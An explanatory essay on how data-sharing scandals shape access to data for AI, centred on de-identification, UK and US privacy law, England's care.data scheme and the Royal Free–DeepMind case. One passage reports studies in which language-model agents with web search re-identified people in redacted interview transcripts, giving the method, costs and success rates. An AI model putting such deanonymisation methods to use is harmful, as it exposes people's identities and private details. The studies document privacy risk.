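# How data-sharing scandals change which data can be used for AI

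## What data AI uses and how a scandal can change access to it

A data-sharing scandal is a public controversy over who received people's data and for what purpose, whether or not anyone broke a law. Some have involved medical records, as when England's health service tried to pool family doctors' files in the care.data scheme and then abandoned it. Others have involved what people typed into a search engine or a chatbot. AI developers and researchers depend on such records but rarely own them. After a scandal, the organization that holds the records may let fewer people use them, attach new conditions, or change nothing.

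### What developers use the data for

Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns. A hospital model might learn from ten years of doctors' notes, and a chatbot from past conversations in which users marked answers as good or bad. Evaluation data are examples that developers keep out of training and use to test the model. A hospital might set aside notes from a ward that supplied none of the training notes, and a chatbot company might hold back a few hundred questions about medicines with answers checked by a pharmacist. The separation matters because a model can do well on material like its training data and badly elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a study of software that strips names from clinical notes, cites a model that was trained on one research collection and found only 39% of the names in another, made up of nurses'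 notes. Older tools that look words up in a dictionary found 97%.

Deployment data are records of how people use a released AI system and how it responds. In a hospital, they might be every warning from a sepsis alarm and what the nurse did next. For a chatbot, they are mainly its conversations with users.

Deployment data becomes training data when a company trains its next model on past chats, and people who typed questions to get answers may object to that. Medicine has older terms for the same change. Direct care means using a record to treat the patient it describes, and secondary use means using it for research, planning or product development. Training a model on old patient notes is secondary use, even if the model later helps other patients.

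### Why nobody can simply publish the records

Patients tell doctors things in confidence, so a hospital cannot post its files online. Deleting the names first does not always hide who the patients are. For example, an invented patient, Ruth Calder, is the 54-year-old head teacher of the only secondary school in a small town, and was admitted to the county hospital with acromegaly, a rare hormonal disorder. Without her name, the record still describes a woman of 54 who runs that school and has that disease, so any parent at the school could identify her.

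Removing names from medical records does not always make them anonymous, because someone may be able to match the remaining details to a public list. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Many American states were releasing hospital data that left out names but included those last three fields. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, while its five ZIP codes, two sexes and about 100 years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, so most combinations that occur belong to one person. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that the three fields were likely to single out 87% of Americans. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney later described 87% as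 an upper figure and acknowledged that others had challenged it. She also recalled matching records this way to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. With more fields, the estimated share is higher. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans, though that number comes from a statistical model and not from an actual search for people.

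Ruth's record can therefore exist in several states. De-identified data have had names and other direct identifiers removed, though a person may still be recognisable, as Ruth is to the parents. Pseudonymised data replace the identity with a code that keeps one person's records linked. Ruth's scan in 2023 and her operation in 2025 might both sit under number 40718, and the hospital keeps a separate key linking that number to her name. Researchers want linked records so they can follow a patient over time, but a longer history also makes the patient easier to recognise. Data are anonymous when nobody could realistically identify her from them, as in a count of all the women in their fifties whom English hospitals treated for hormonal disorders that year. Such a count is safe to publish but of little use for training a model on individual cases.

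Identifying details are harder to remove from written notes than from tables. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that occupation, geography, family relationships and a long medical history can allow sensitive facts to be recovered after explicit identifiers are removed, and that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), the name of a specialist unit, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together be enough to identify a patient in children's cancer care.

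Chat logs have the same weakness, and no standard format that would make them easier to clean. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published 1,250 interviews its AI had conducted with professionals about their work, after removing some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) asked a language model which of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, and it picked out 24. A second model, with web search, then looked for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the top-rated matches by hand and confirmed six, some of them theses with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

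Six in 24 is a high rate, but it comes from a selected group. When Wen and Li (2026) extended the work to all 1,250 interviews in *AgentDoxx*, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no list of true identities, so they could not tell how many matches they had missed. They then wrote 822 artificial interviews around real people whose identities they knew, and the five strongest set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. Those people had all posted about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages, which makes them easier to find than most chatbot users. Wen and Li also masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts that attackers could solve, and at least one attacker still solved 85.3% of them. Some other kinds of text have been harder to match to people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) cites a test in which even the best models struggled with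 anonymised court decisions.

### Who decides on access

People sometimes have a say in whether others use their records. Consent means nobody uses the data until the person agrees, while an opt-out lets others use it unless the person objects. England has had a national data opt-out since May 2018, which lets people keep their confidential patient information out of research and planning, according to *Introducing patient data* by Understanding Patient Data, a body that explains health data to the British public. The NHS defines confidential patient information as something that identifies a person joined to something about their care, so the opt-out does not apply to de-identified data, as Understanding Patient Data points out. A researcher could still receive the record of someone who opted out, with the name removed. The opt-out also does not cover the NHS Federated Data Platform, software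 that connects hospitals' data systems, because the NHS classes that processing as direct care in *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records*.

The data controller makes most decisions about access. In UK and EU law, this is the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. A hospital is the controller of its patients' records. A software firm that handles them on the hospital's instructions is a processor and may not decide to use them for new purposes. A chatbot company is usually the controller of its own logs, so it both holds the data and decides who else may see them, within the limits of the law and its promises to users. Anthropic made such a decision when it released the interviews. Regulators investigate, issue guidance and impose penalties, but they seldom choose who gets a dataset.

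In the UK and the EU, data protection law covers any information about an identifiable living person, whoever holds it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), judges whether people are identifiable by the means someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available, according to its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* Data that were outside the law a few years ago can therefore come back under it when an attack costs fifty cents a transcript. Pseudonymised data remain personal data for whoever holds the key. A controller can use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the old one, people give fresh consent, or there is a clear legal basis in the public interest, and scientific research automatically counts as compatible, according to the ICO's *Pseudonymisation*. Re-identifying people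 without the controller's permission is a crime in the UK, with a defence for researchers who test the protection in the public interest and report what they find. The EU's rules come from the same regulation, the GDPR, but *ICO and EDPB* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, describes significant differences between the British and European regulators over when, if ever, pseudonymised data can count as anonymous for a recipient without the key. English health records are also protected by the common-law duty of confidence. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows uses that would otherwise breach that duty, and the national opt-out applies to those uses unless they have an exemption, according to NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document*.

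The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to particular holders of health data. Its Privacy Rule binds "covered entities", which the federal health department (HHS) lists as health plans, claims clearing houses and providers that do certain business electronically. It also binds their business associates, which are outside firms that need patients' information to do work for them. HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* explains that a hospital must sign a written contract with such a firm setting out exactly what the firm will do. Any other outside body needs the patient's written authorisation or a purpose that the Rule permits without one, according to Boston University's *Administrative Requirements*. Alternatively, the hospital can de-identify the data in one of two ways. A qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of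 identification is very small. Under the "Safe Harbor" method, the hospital instead removes 18 types of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains under both methods, but the Privacy Rule does not restrict what anyone does with the de-identified data.

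De-identification therefore has different consequences under the two systems. Safe Harbor would require an American hospital to remove Ruth's birthday, town and admission dates from her record, but the hospital could then give the record to a technology company without her knowledge. A British hospital that removed the same details would still have to consider whether the company could identify her. When a member of the public asks a chatbot about a lump, HIPAA ordinarily does not apply to the conversation, because the chatbot company is neither a covered entity nor a business associate.

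### What a scandal can change

Access can change in four ways, and a single scandal may bring about several of them.

A scandal can change which people are in the data, usually because more of them opt out. This change often matters more than the drop in numbers. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have diabetes, and 100 people leave the dataset, 30 of them diabetic. The remaining 900 include 70 diabetics, so the apparent rate falls from 10% to 7.8%, and a model trained on their data learns from a group that no longer represents the original 1,000. This is selection bias, error that arises when the people missing from a dataset differ from those who remain. If the 100 had left at random, the rate would have stayed near 10%.

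A scandal can also change what a data controller allows its data to be used for. A hospital that once released records for "research" might afterwards allow academic studies but not product development, or let planners use the records but not anyone training a model.

The older practice was to send researchers a copy of the data, but the NHS is moving towards secure data environments, controlled computer systems in which approved researchers analyse data without taking them away. Outside the NHS, these are usually called trusted research environments. Before results leave the system, staff check that they contain no personal data, a step called output checking. This works better for a table of averages than for an AI model. A language model trained on clinical notes can reveal information about particular patients, which is the leakage that *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation* set out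 to measure, and a reviewer cannot read a model line by line.

Finally, data holders decide who may apply for access. MIMIC-IV, a large American collection of de-identified hospital records, has comparatively light conditions. For the experiments in *CURA* (2026), which used language models to predict patients' risks, one team member completed training in human-subjects research and accepted a data use agreement. Other holders require an approved project, and some exclude companies or applicants from certain countries.

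A scandal often leaves access to the data unchanged. Li told Anthropic about the interviews the day after their release and asked it to take them down, or at least hide them. The company replied that participants had consented to publication and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more as of 8 January 2026.

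### Telling a cause from a coincidence

A change in data access that follows a scandal may have another cause. Finding out starts with comparing, before and after the scandal, who could use which data, for what, where, and on what terms. If the data holder had already planned the change before the scandal, the scandal at most sped it up.

Access to data can also change because of a new law, cost or commercial interest. A new law binds everyone who holds similar data, so if the law was the cause, access should also have changed at institutions that nobody had criticised. If cost was the cause, there should be evidence in budgets and staffing. Commercial interest is likely where a company stops sharing data for free and starts selling them, or keeps them for its own models. What the decision-makers wrote at the time is better evidence than what they said later, when the scandal may have become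 a convenient reason to give or an embarrassing one. The case that a scandal caused the change is strongest if the decision-makers named it, acted soon afterwards and changed what people had objected to.

A scandal and a law can both explain a change in access to data, since the scandal may lead Parliament to pass the law that makes the change. England's national opt-out for health records began in May 2018, the same month the GDPR took effect. The GDPR does not require such an opt-out, so the timing alone does not show that the law caused it. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health information, recommended the opt-out, so the explanation has to start with why the Guardian did so.

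## The care.data scheme, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 NHS England, the body that runs the health service, announced care.data, a scheme to bring the records of every GP practice into one national database. It closed the scheme in July 2016, before any practice had sent data. English patients already had two opt-outs, which the government had created for care.data, when the National Data Guardian recommended a single national opt-out in 2016. The dispute over the scheme still changed access to hospital records, which the NHS had been supplying to outside organisations for years without most patients knowing.

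### What the scheme would have collected

Since the 1980s the NHS has recorded every hospital admission in a database called the Hospital Episode Statistics (HES). HES leaves out prescriptions and test results, so a researcher could see that a diabetic patient had lost a foot but not her blood sugar levels or the drugs she had taken. GPs hold most of that information.

Under care.data, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the NHS's national data body, would have extracted data from GP records every month. According to Presser, Hruskova and colleagues in *Care.data and access to UK health records*, this data would have included diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. It would also have included each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex, to link the GP record to the same person's hospital record.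 The scheme excluded handwritten notes and some sensitive items, including HIV status, abortions and IVF treatment.

Section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 let the HSCIC require the data from GPs without patients' consent. But GPs were still the data controllers of their records, so the Data Protection Act 1998 required them to tell patients about a new use. GPs could therefore break the 2012 Act by withholding the data, or the 1998 Act by releasing them without informing patients.

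The HSCIC planned to publish totals and averages for large groups. It would share pseudonymised records of individuals with approved analysts for approved purposes, and release identifiable records only in exceptional circumstances, such as a public health emergency. Universities, hospital trusts, think tanks, drug companies and insurers could have applied for the pseudonymised records, for a fee. In 2013 the HSCIC acknowledged a risk that someone could maliciously re-identify patients from these records.

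In April 2013 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, promised that patients could object in two ways, according to an article in The Conversation. A Type 1 objection stopped identifiable data from leaving the GP practice for anything except the patient's own care. A Type 2 objection stopped the HSCIC from passing on identifiable data about the patient, from any source, for purposes other than care. If Ruth Calder, the invented head teacher with acromegaly, had made only a Type 1 objection, her GP's notes would have stayed in the practice, but the hospital would still have sent the HSCIC a record of her operation. To stop the HSCIC from passing on that record in a form that identified her, she would also have needed a Type 2 objection. She would have registered both objections with her GP, who would have entered a code in her file.

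### The leaflet, the GPs and the insurers

The HSCIC meant to start extracting data in September 2013. In August, GPs received a letter giving them eight weeks to tell their patients about the scheme. They replied that they lacked the time and money, and some of their local committees considered a boycott. In October NHS England agreed to run a £2 million publicity campaign, and in January 2014 it sent a leaflet called "Better information means better care" to 26.5 million homes.

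An independent oversight panel advised that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but the leaflet had already gone to the printers. It had no opt-out form, so patients who wanted to object had to speak to their practice. The leaflets were not addressed to anyone, and some arrived inside takeaway menus. In a BBC poll in February 2014, 29% of 860 adults remembered receiving one. The scheme would therefore have treated millions of people who had never heard of it as willing. The original design also gave patients no way to withdraw their records after the first upload. In a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, 41% said they would opt out themselves and 16% were undecided.

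In February 2014 the press reported that the NHS Information Centre, the HSCIC's predecessor, had supplied hospital data to an actuarial body, which used them to study insurance pricing. Many people took this to mean that insurers could look up their medical records. Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director of the HSCIC, later called that a widespread misunderstanding, since the data consisted of codes and numbers, normally without names or addresses. But he also wrote, in *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014), that the records supplied under such agreements were "not anonymised", because someone might identify a patient by linking them to other data.

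The public was objecting both to the planned collection of GP records and to an existing trade in hospital records. For *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed 27 researchers, GPs and members of the public in 2016, including people who had opted out of the scheme or campaigned against it. One interviewee said, "The fire storm around care.data was only partially about care.data." People were also angry to learn that the NHS had been releasing hospital data for 25 years.

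NHS England postponed the start from April to the autumn of 2014. In its announcement, NHS England (2014) treated the problem mainly as one of publicity. It said patients needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object, so the awareness campaign would run for another six months. It also promised to consider closer scrutiny of how the data would be used.

### From the pause to the closure

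In March newspapers revealed that PA Consulting had obtained the entire HES hospital dataset. In April the HSCIC published a list of its recent data releases, which had gone to 160 organisations, 56 of them private companies. It had released pseudonymised data 347 times and identifiable data 75 times.

In October 2014 NHS England chose four areas for a pilot: Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen. Together they had 265 practices and two million patients. This time each patient was to receive an addressed letter, starting in Blackburn with Darwen in June 2015. In July George Freeman, the life sciences minister, told Parliament that any national roll-out would depend on an evaluation of the pilots, and that the evaluation had to wait until the National Data Guardian had assessed the safeguards (Freeman, 2015, *Medical Records*). The government had created the post of Guardian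 in November 2014 and appointed Dame Fiona Caldicott, who had led earlier reviews of confidentiality in the NHS. In September 2015 it also asked her to design a new consent or opt-out model.

Caldicott reported on 6 July 2016, and Freeman announced the same day that NHS England would close care.data. Caldicott had not been asked to review the scheme, as National Health Executive noted, and had said only that the government should consider its future. Freeman explained in the Department of Health's *Review of health and care data security and consent* that Caldicott's proposed opt-out model went further than the one planned for care.data. The Conversation's article suggested another motive, that Caldicott's proposals took back part of what Hunt had promised in 2013 and it was easier to abandon those promises along with the scheme. Her report gives this some support, since she wanted the HSCIC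 eventually to receive GP data even about patients who had opted out. The government was more cautious, and in the Department of Health's *Your Data* (2017) it promised to honour existing Type 1 objections until 2020 and to consult the Guardian before removing them.

### How many people objected, and who listened

Published figures for the number of objections range from 700,000 to about two million. They come from different dates, and some count people while others count codes in GP files.

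| Date | What was counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Type 2 objections, early estimate | about 700,000 |
| April 2016 | Patients with a Type 2 objection | 2.2% of over 56 million, about 1.2 million |
| May 2016 | Type 1 codes in GP records | 1,461,877 |
| March 2018 | Patients with a Type 2 objection | 2.4% |
| March 2018 | Type 1 codes in GP records | 1,846,250 |
| August 2018 | National data opt-outs, which replaced Type 2 | 1,613,672 |

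The early estimate came from GP software suppliers and appears in Digital Health News' *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015). The first official Type 2 figure is in the HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016), and the Type 1 count followed a month later in its *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016). The March 2018 figures are from *Care Information Choices, England* (2018), published by NHS Digital, as the HSCIC was called from 2016. The last row is from NHS Digital (2018). The Type 2 count includes each patient once, but the Type 1 count may include the same patient at two practices. The HSCIC could not remove the duplicates or tell how many people had made both objections, so adding the two counts gives a meaningless total. Vezyridis and Timmons' figure of 1.5 million opt-outs matches the Type 1 count of May 2016, and "1.9 million" is probably the March 2018 count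 rounded up. *Type 1 objections and the national data opt-out*, from the RCGP, the GPs' professional college, gives 2,085,450 people for March 2018 and attributes the number to NHS Digital, whose own publication gives the lower figure.

Closing the scheme did not reduce the number of recorded objections. Type 1 opt-out codes rose by about 384,000 between May 2016 and March 2018, though some of the increase may be due to patients changing practice.

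Most people who objected do not seem to have opposed data sharing itself. A shared record in Leeds, which lets hospital staff see GP notes when they treat a patient, had 67 opt-outs among 760,000 patients, or about one in 11,000. The national rate of Type 2 objections was one in 45. Losing one patient in 45 would do little harm to most national statistics, but the rate varied by place. In April 2016 it was above 5% in about one in 23 local NHS areas, so selection bias would have been a greater concern in studies of just one of those areas.

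For more than two years, Type 2 objections had no effect. GPs entered the codes, but nobody directed the HSCIC to collect them, so it did not know who had objected and went on releasing their data. It also feared that the code, as written, would block information needed to invite people for cancer screening. In November 2015 the ICO, the data protection regulator, found that the HSCIC had broken the Data Protection Act, but accepted its promise to fix the problem instead of issuing an enforcement notice. The HSCIC began applying the objections on 29 April 2016, after a direction from Hunt, according to its *Minute of Chair's Action* (2016). In July 2018 NHS Digital disclosed that a GP software company's coding error had kept it from receiving the objections of about 150,000 more patients, some dating from 2015.

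The ICO's agreement with the HSCIC also made a large exception for data anonymised in line with the ICO's code of practice, to which the HSCIC did not have to apply Type 2 objections. The campaign group medConfidential complained in July 2016 that HES releases did not meet that standard. In its reply, *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016), the ICO described how NHS Digital replaced direct identifiers with a code, encrypted it differently for each purpose, and used contracts to forbid recipients from re-identifying anyone or linking the data without approval. The ICO accepted that these safeguards corresponded to its code, though it said that whether a particular release was anonymous would depend on the case. Two years earlier, Partridge had called similar data "not anonymised". Tighter contracts account for some of the difference, but the classification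 determined whether an objection applied, so a patient's hospital record, with a code in place of the name, could still go to a research team after the patient had objected.

### What changed afterwards

The first consequence was Partridge's review, which the HSCIC's board requested on 5 March 2014, a week after MPs on the Health Committee had questioned earlier releases. The accountants PwC examined the 3,059 releases recorded by the old Information Centre from 2005 to 2013. Universities had received 879 of them and private companies 588, and in two cases staff could not say who had the data. A contractor had handled HES releases until 2009, and PwC found no confirmation of committee approval for any release it sampled from that period. PwC found no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, and no patient had complained of a breach of confidentiality.

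The review mostly led to more checks. *Summary of HSCIC progress against the review recommendations* (Partridge, 2014) reports that by November 2014 the HSCIC had a single application process and a standard contract, and had begun auditing recipients. It also published a quarterly register of releases. The scandal probably hastened this change but did not start it, since the board had requested quarterly reports on recipients in January, before the story about insurers broke. Some researchers lost data because of the checks. The HSCIC suspended nine university studies that lacked a legal permission, then found similar problems in nearly 30 more cases, and a backlog of applications built up. It also wrote to 542 recipients whose agreements had expired, but by 11 November only 127 organisations had certified that they had destroyed their data. Partly because old copies were slow to recover,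 Partridge had recommended letting researchers analyse data without taking them away, and the HSCIC began building a secure facility in Leeds, initially for the care.data pilots.

The Care Act 2014 limited releases of potentially identifiable data to purposes that benefit health and social care, and the HSCIC's new contract banned solely commercial uses. A drug company could still apply for data to use in a project that might improve treatment, but an insurer could no longer use the data just to set its prices. Three reinsurance companies still held data under agreements running to 2015 and 2016, and the HSCIC asked them to delete it before the new law took effect. Some in the industry resisted at first, then accepted that anonymous data would be enough for their analyses.

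The advisory group on data releases was largely an existing check, given more independence and a wider remit. The HSCIC's *Addendum to the review of data releases* shows that the Information Centre had had a Data Access Advisory Group since 2010. After Partridge's review, four of its six members came from outside the HSCIC, and it considered every request for data that could identify someone. By 2018 its successor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data, had taken over this work. Both groups were advisory and could not stop a release on their own authority.

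Caldicott's review led to the national data opt-out. The National Data Guardian (2016) tested two versions, one with separate choices about running the NHS and about research, and one with a single choice covering both. People found the single choice simpler, but some NHS managers feared that patients who disliked research would also withdraw from the data used to plan local services. She recommended an opt-out and further testing of both versions, and the government eventually chose the single question. Caldicott exempted de-identified data because health planners and researchers needed complete records and because people in her focus groups were broadly content to share anonymous information. Those people often took "anonymous" to mean little more than having the name removed, so their answers are weak evidence that the public would accept the release of detailed pseudonymised histories.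 She also proposed criminal penalties for re-identifying people, which Parliament later enacted.

Caldicott proposed that the HSCIC should eventually receive identifiable data from GPs regardless of any opt-out, de-identify the data itself, and supply researchers with data from the complete set. She said that this needed careful consideration with GPs and the public, and that existing arrangements should stay for the time being.

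The national data opt-out replaced Type 2 objections in May 2018, and NHS Digital converted existing objections automatically. Patients could now register online or by phone without going through their GP. For people who had already objected, the main change was in scope. A Type 2 objection had applied only to data leaving NHS Digital, while the new opt-out was due to cover the whole health and care system by 2020. Nothing changed for researchers using pseudonymised hospital data, because the opt-out did not apply to that data.

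Before care.data, the NHS Constitution let patients ask that their data be used only for their care, though Caldicott found that they had no easy way to do so. The scandal led to a national mechanism for making that request, because the government asked Caldicott to design one while care.data was stalled. It then gave her proposal as its reason for closing the scheme.

### What researchers could obtain after 2016

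Supporters of care.data can fairly say that fear of misuse deprived patients of a valuable resource. Researchers who linked a national register of kidney patients to HES found that hospital admissions were 69% higher, and deaths 33% higher, among patients who had a two-day break between dialysis sessions. That finding gave hospitals a reason to change their dialysis schedules. Most care happens outside hospital, and national GP records would have let researchers ask similar questions about it. Health service planners told Caldicott that without GP data they could not easily tell whether a new service worked. Some researchers told Vezyridis and Timmons that the care.data affair had already harmed their work.

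Its critics answer that the scheme failed through its own faults. In an assessment published by Understanding Patient Data (2018), someone who had sat on the advisory groups for both care.data and the national opt-out blamed poor communication, an unclear opt-out and weak governance. The care.data group first met two months after the programme's launch, whereas the national opt-out group began work a year before launch. The HSCIC was also offering people a choice that it had no means of carrying out, which publicity could not have fixed. Many objectors supported research in principle, and some told Vezyridis and Timmons that they might opt back in if the scheme changed.

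About 98% of patients never made a Type 2 objection, so opt-outs alone would have left a very large dataset. NHS England gave up the GP collection because it could not show that the programme deserved the trust it needed. The low objection rate does not prove public support, since most people did not remember the leaflet. One researcher suspected that officials avoided asking people to opt in because many would have refused.

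For hospital data, the critics have the better case. After 2016 a university team could still apply to NHS Digital for pseudonymised HES records covering the whole country, including people who had opted out. The team had to explain its purpose, sign a contract and accept audits, and it might wait longer than before. Researchers thought the controls held back some worthwhile studies, but several thought it right to be over-cautious. The new rules mainly hurt companies whose purposes had little to do with health, and so addressed the objection people had raised.

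After care.data ended, researchers still had no national set of GP records linked to hospital care. They could use older databases such as the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, THIN and QResearch, which drew on practices that had joined them. In 2017 the government planned for NHS Digital to de-identify GP data on collection by September 2019. When the NHS tried again to collect GP records nationally in 2021, another wave of patients opted out. Better rules for releasing data had not persuaded enough GPs and patients to supply the missing records, so AI developers had nowhere to apply for the whole country's GP histories to train a model.

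The Care Act limits and the new contracts governed what the HSCIC released, but a hospital was still the controller of its own patients' records and could make its own agreement with a company. The Royal Free in London did so with DeepMind in 2015, when the care.data pilots had not yet started.

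## The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. DeepMind was a London AI company owned by Google and had never worked in healthcare. By the end of the year it held identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, and the trust had told none of them. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. Streams, the app that DeepMind built, applied a fixed rule and did not learn from the data, though people often remember the case as one about training AI on patients' records.

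### The agreement and the records

The trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK on 29 September 2015. The agreement's purposes went well beyond kidney care, as Powles and Hodson showed in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). Powles was a Cambridge researcher in law and computing, and Hodson was the journalist who first reported the scale of the deal. The agreement let DeepMind build tools for detection and diagnosis "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", along with an analytics platform for hospitals called Patient Rescue. No clause ruled out machine learning or barred Google from linking the records to its other data.

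The Court of Appeal described the records in *Prismall v Google* (2024), its judgment in a later lawsuit. The trust's computers generated a message whenever staff admitted or discharged a patient, ordered a test or received a result, and some messages included notes that staff had typed. That autumn the trust sent DeepMind five years of past records, followed by a live feed of new ones. The records covered everyone who had attended its hospitals since September 2010 and people whose GPs had sent blood samples to its laboratories. A man who had a broken wrist set in 2012 and never came back would have been in the data by name, although the app could help him only if he returned.

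The only outside check before the records moved was a self-assessment form about computer security. NHS Digital approved it in December, when DeepMind already had the data. Neither the trust nor DeepMind consulted the ICO about the transfer or applied under section 251, the legal route for using confidential records without consent. DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. Hodson reported the number in *New Scientist* on 29 April. Critics objected that the trust had not asked its patients, that many of the records had nothing to do with kidneys, and that DeepMind belonged to the world's largest advertising company. In May the trust pointed out that patients could opt out.

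### What Streams did with the records

In June 2014, NHS England published a national algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. It uses a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and follows fixed steps to decide whether to raise an alert. The Streams app ran that algorithm on the trust's blood results and sent any alerts to a nurse's or doctor's phone, along with the patient's earlier results. According to Royal Free London, the law firm Linklaters, which audited the app in 2018, described it as a "simple decision tree" that used no artificial intelligence.

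A machine-learning model would instead have worked out its own rule from thousands of past cases. There was a medical reason to want one, because the national algorithm raises false alarms for people with long-term kidney disease and treats an eight-year-old and a 92-year-old alike. DeepMind explained in *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* that it planned to develop something better. In October 2015 it applied for ethical approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury from de-identified Royal Free records, and an NHS committee granted it on 10 November.

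DeepMind then dropped the project. It said the clinicians' most urgent problem was getting an alert to the right person, since they still depended on pagers and shared computers. It also said its team was too small in 2015 to do both jobs, partly because separate groups would have had to handle the identifiable data for Streams and the de-identified data for research.

Other documents suggest that the interest in research continued after 2015. DeepMind and the trust signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2016, and Powles and Hodson found that one of DeepMind's aims in it was to obtain data for machine-learning research. In July 2016 the trust wrote a letter to the National Data Guardian that also suggested research beyond Streams. DeepMind promised publicly that it would never connect the records to Google accounts or products, but the 2015 agreement did not bind it to that promise.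 A reader of the contract could reasonably conclude that the records might later be used as training data, though there is no evidence that they were.

### The ruling of July 2017

The ICO investigated for just over a year and published its findings on 3 July 2017. They covered DeepMind's testing of Streams, before any clinician relied on it to treat patients.

The ICO found that the trust had not adequately told patients what it was doing with their records, and so had denied them the chance to object. In its letter to the trust, quoted by Digital Health, the ICO gave the example of someone who goes to an emergency department and does not expect another organisation to use the visit to test a mobile app.

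The ICO was also not persuaded that testing required 1.6 million records, and called the number excessive. Google later gave evidence that the testing had used the data of only 200 to 300 patients. If so, DeepMind held the records of more than 5,000 patients for every patient whose data it used in testing. Lawyers for the patients disputed the figure, because the ICO's letter described all 1.6 million records as processed for testing, and the Court of Appeal did not need to settle the point. The best argument for sending everything is that nobody knows in advance who will develop kidney injury, and a doctor who receives an alert needs the patient's history at once. Powles and Hodson replied that DeepMind could have fetched a patient's history after the blood test that starts the algorithm. DeepMind would then not have received the records of patients who never had the test, such as the man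 with the broken wrist.

The trust had no valid legal basis for the processing, and the ICO found that it had breached its duty of confidence to patients. That finding was the most disputed, because the trust had relied on the claim that testing Streams was direct care.

The ICO also said that the contract did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind received only the minimum data and used them only for limited purposes. The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people in the data, only after the records had been transferred, as the ICO noted in *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*.

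All of these findings were against the trust, because the ICO treated it as the data controller and DeepMind as a processor acting on its instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was a joint controller, since it had considerable freedom to decide how to structure and analyse the records. The National Data Guardian's panel had also thought that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers. The law firm Allen & Overy took the opposite view. Its *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (A&O Shearman, 2017) called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", because most of the same failings would have arisen if the hospital had built the app itself. The firm was right about the legal findings, but the public had objected to Google, and the ICO's decision placed no new duties on Google or DeepMind.

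The ICO could have imposed a fine of up to £500,000 but did not. Allen & Overy's lawyers thought this was because the law allowed a fine only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) that a breach on this scale might have been expected to bring a penalty close to the maximum. The firm later represented the patients who sued Google.

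The trust signed an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect confidentiality in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit and share the results. It did not have to take the records back, although the National Data Guardian had suggested in October 2016 that it consider doing so. Streams was already in use on the wards by the time of the ruling and kept running while the trust carried out the undertaking.

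### Whether testing an app is direct care

Hospital staff can look at a patient's record without asking because a person who seeks treatment is assumed to consent. This implied consent covers only direct care. The trust argued that it covered the transfer to DeepMind because doctors would use Streams to treat patients.

In October 2016, Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, told the ICO in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016) that the data could not have been shared for care because clinicians were not yet using Streams. In December, she told the trust in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it.

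The trust replied that Caldicott had misunderstood. It said it had used identifiable data only to test the app before full deployment, not to develop it (Royal Free London, 2016). The Court of Appeal later recorded that DeepMind had built the app with made-up data. Caldicott accepted the distinction but did not change her conclusion. She wrote in February 2017 that the trust had transferred the records to test Streams, not to care for patients.

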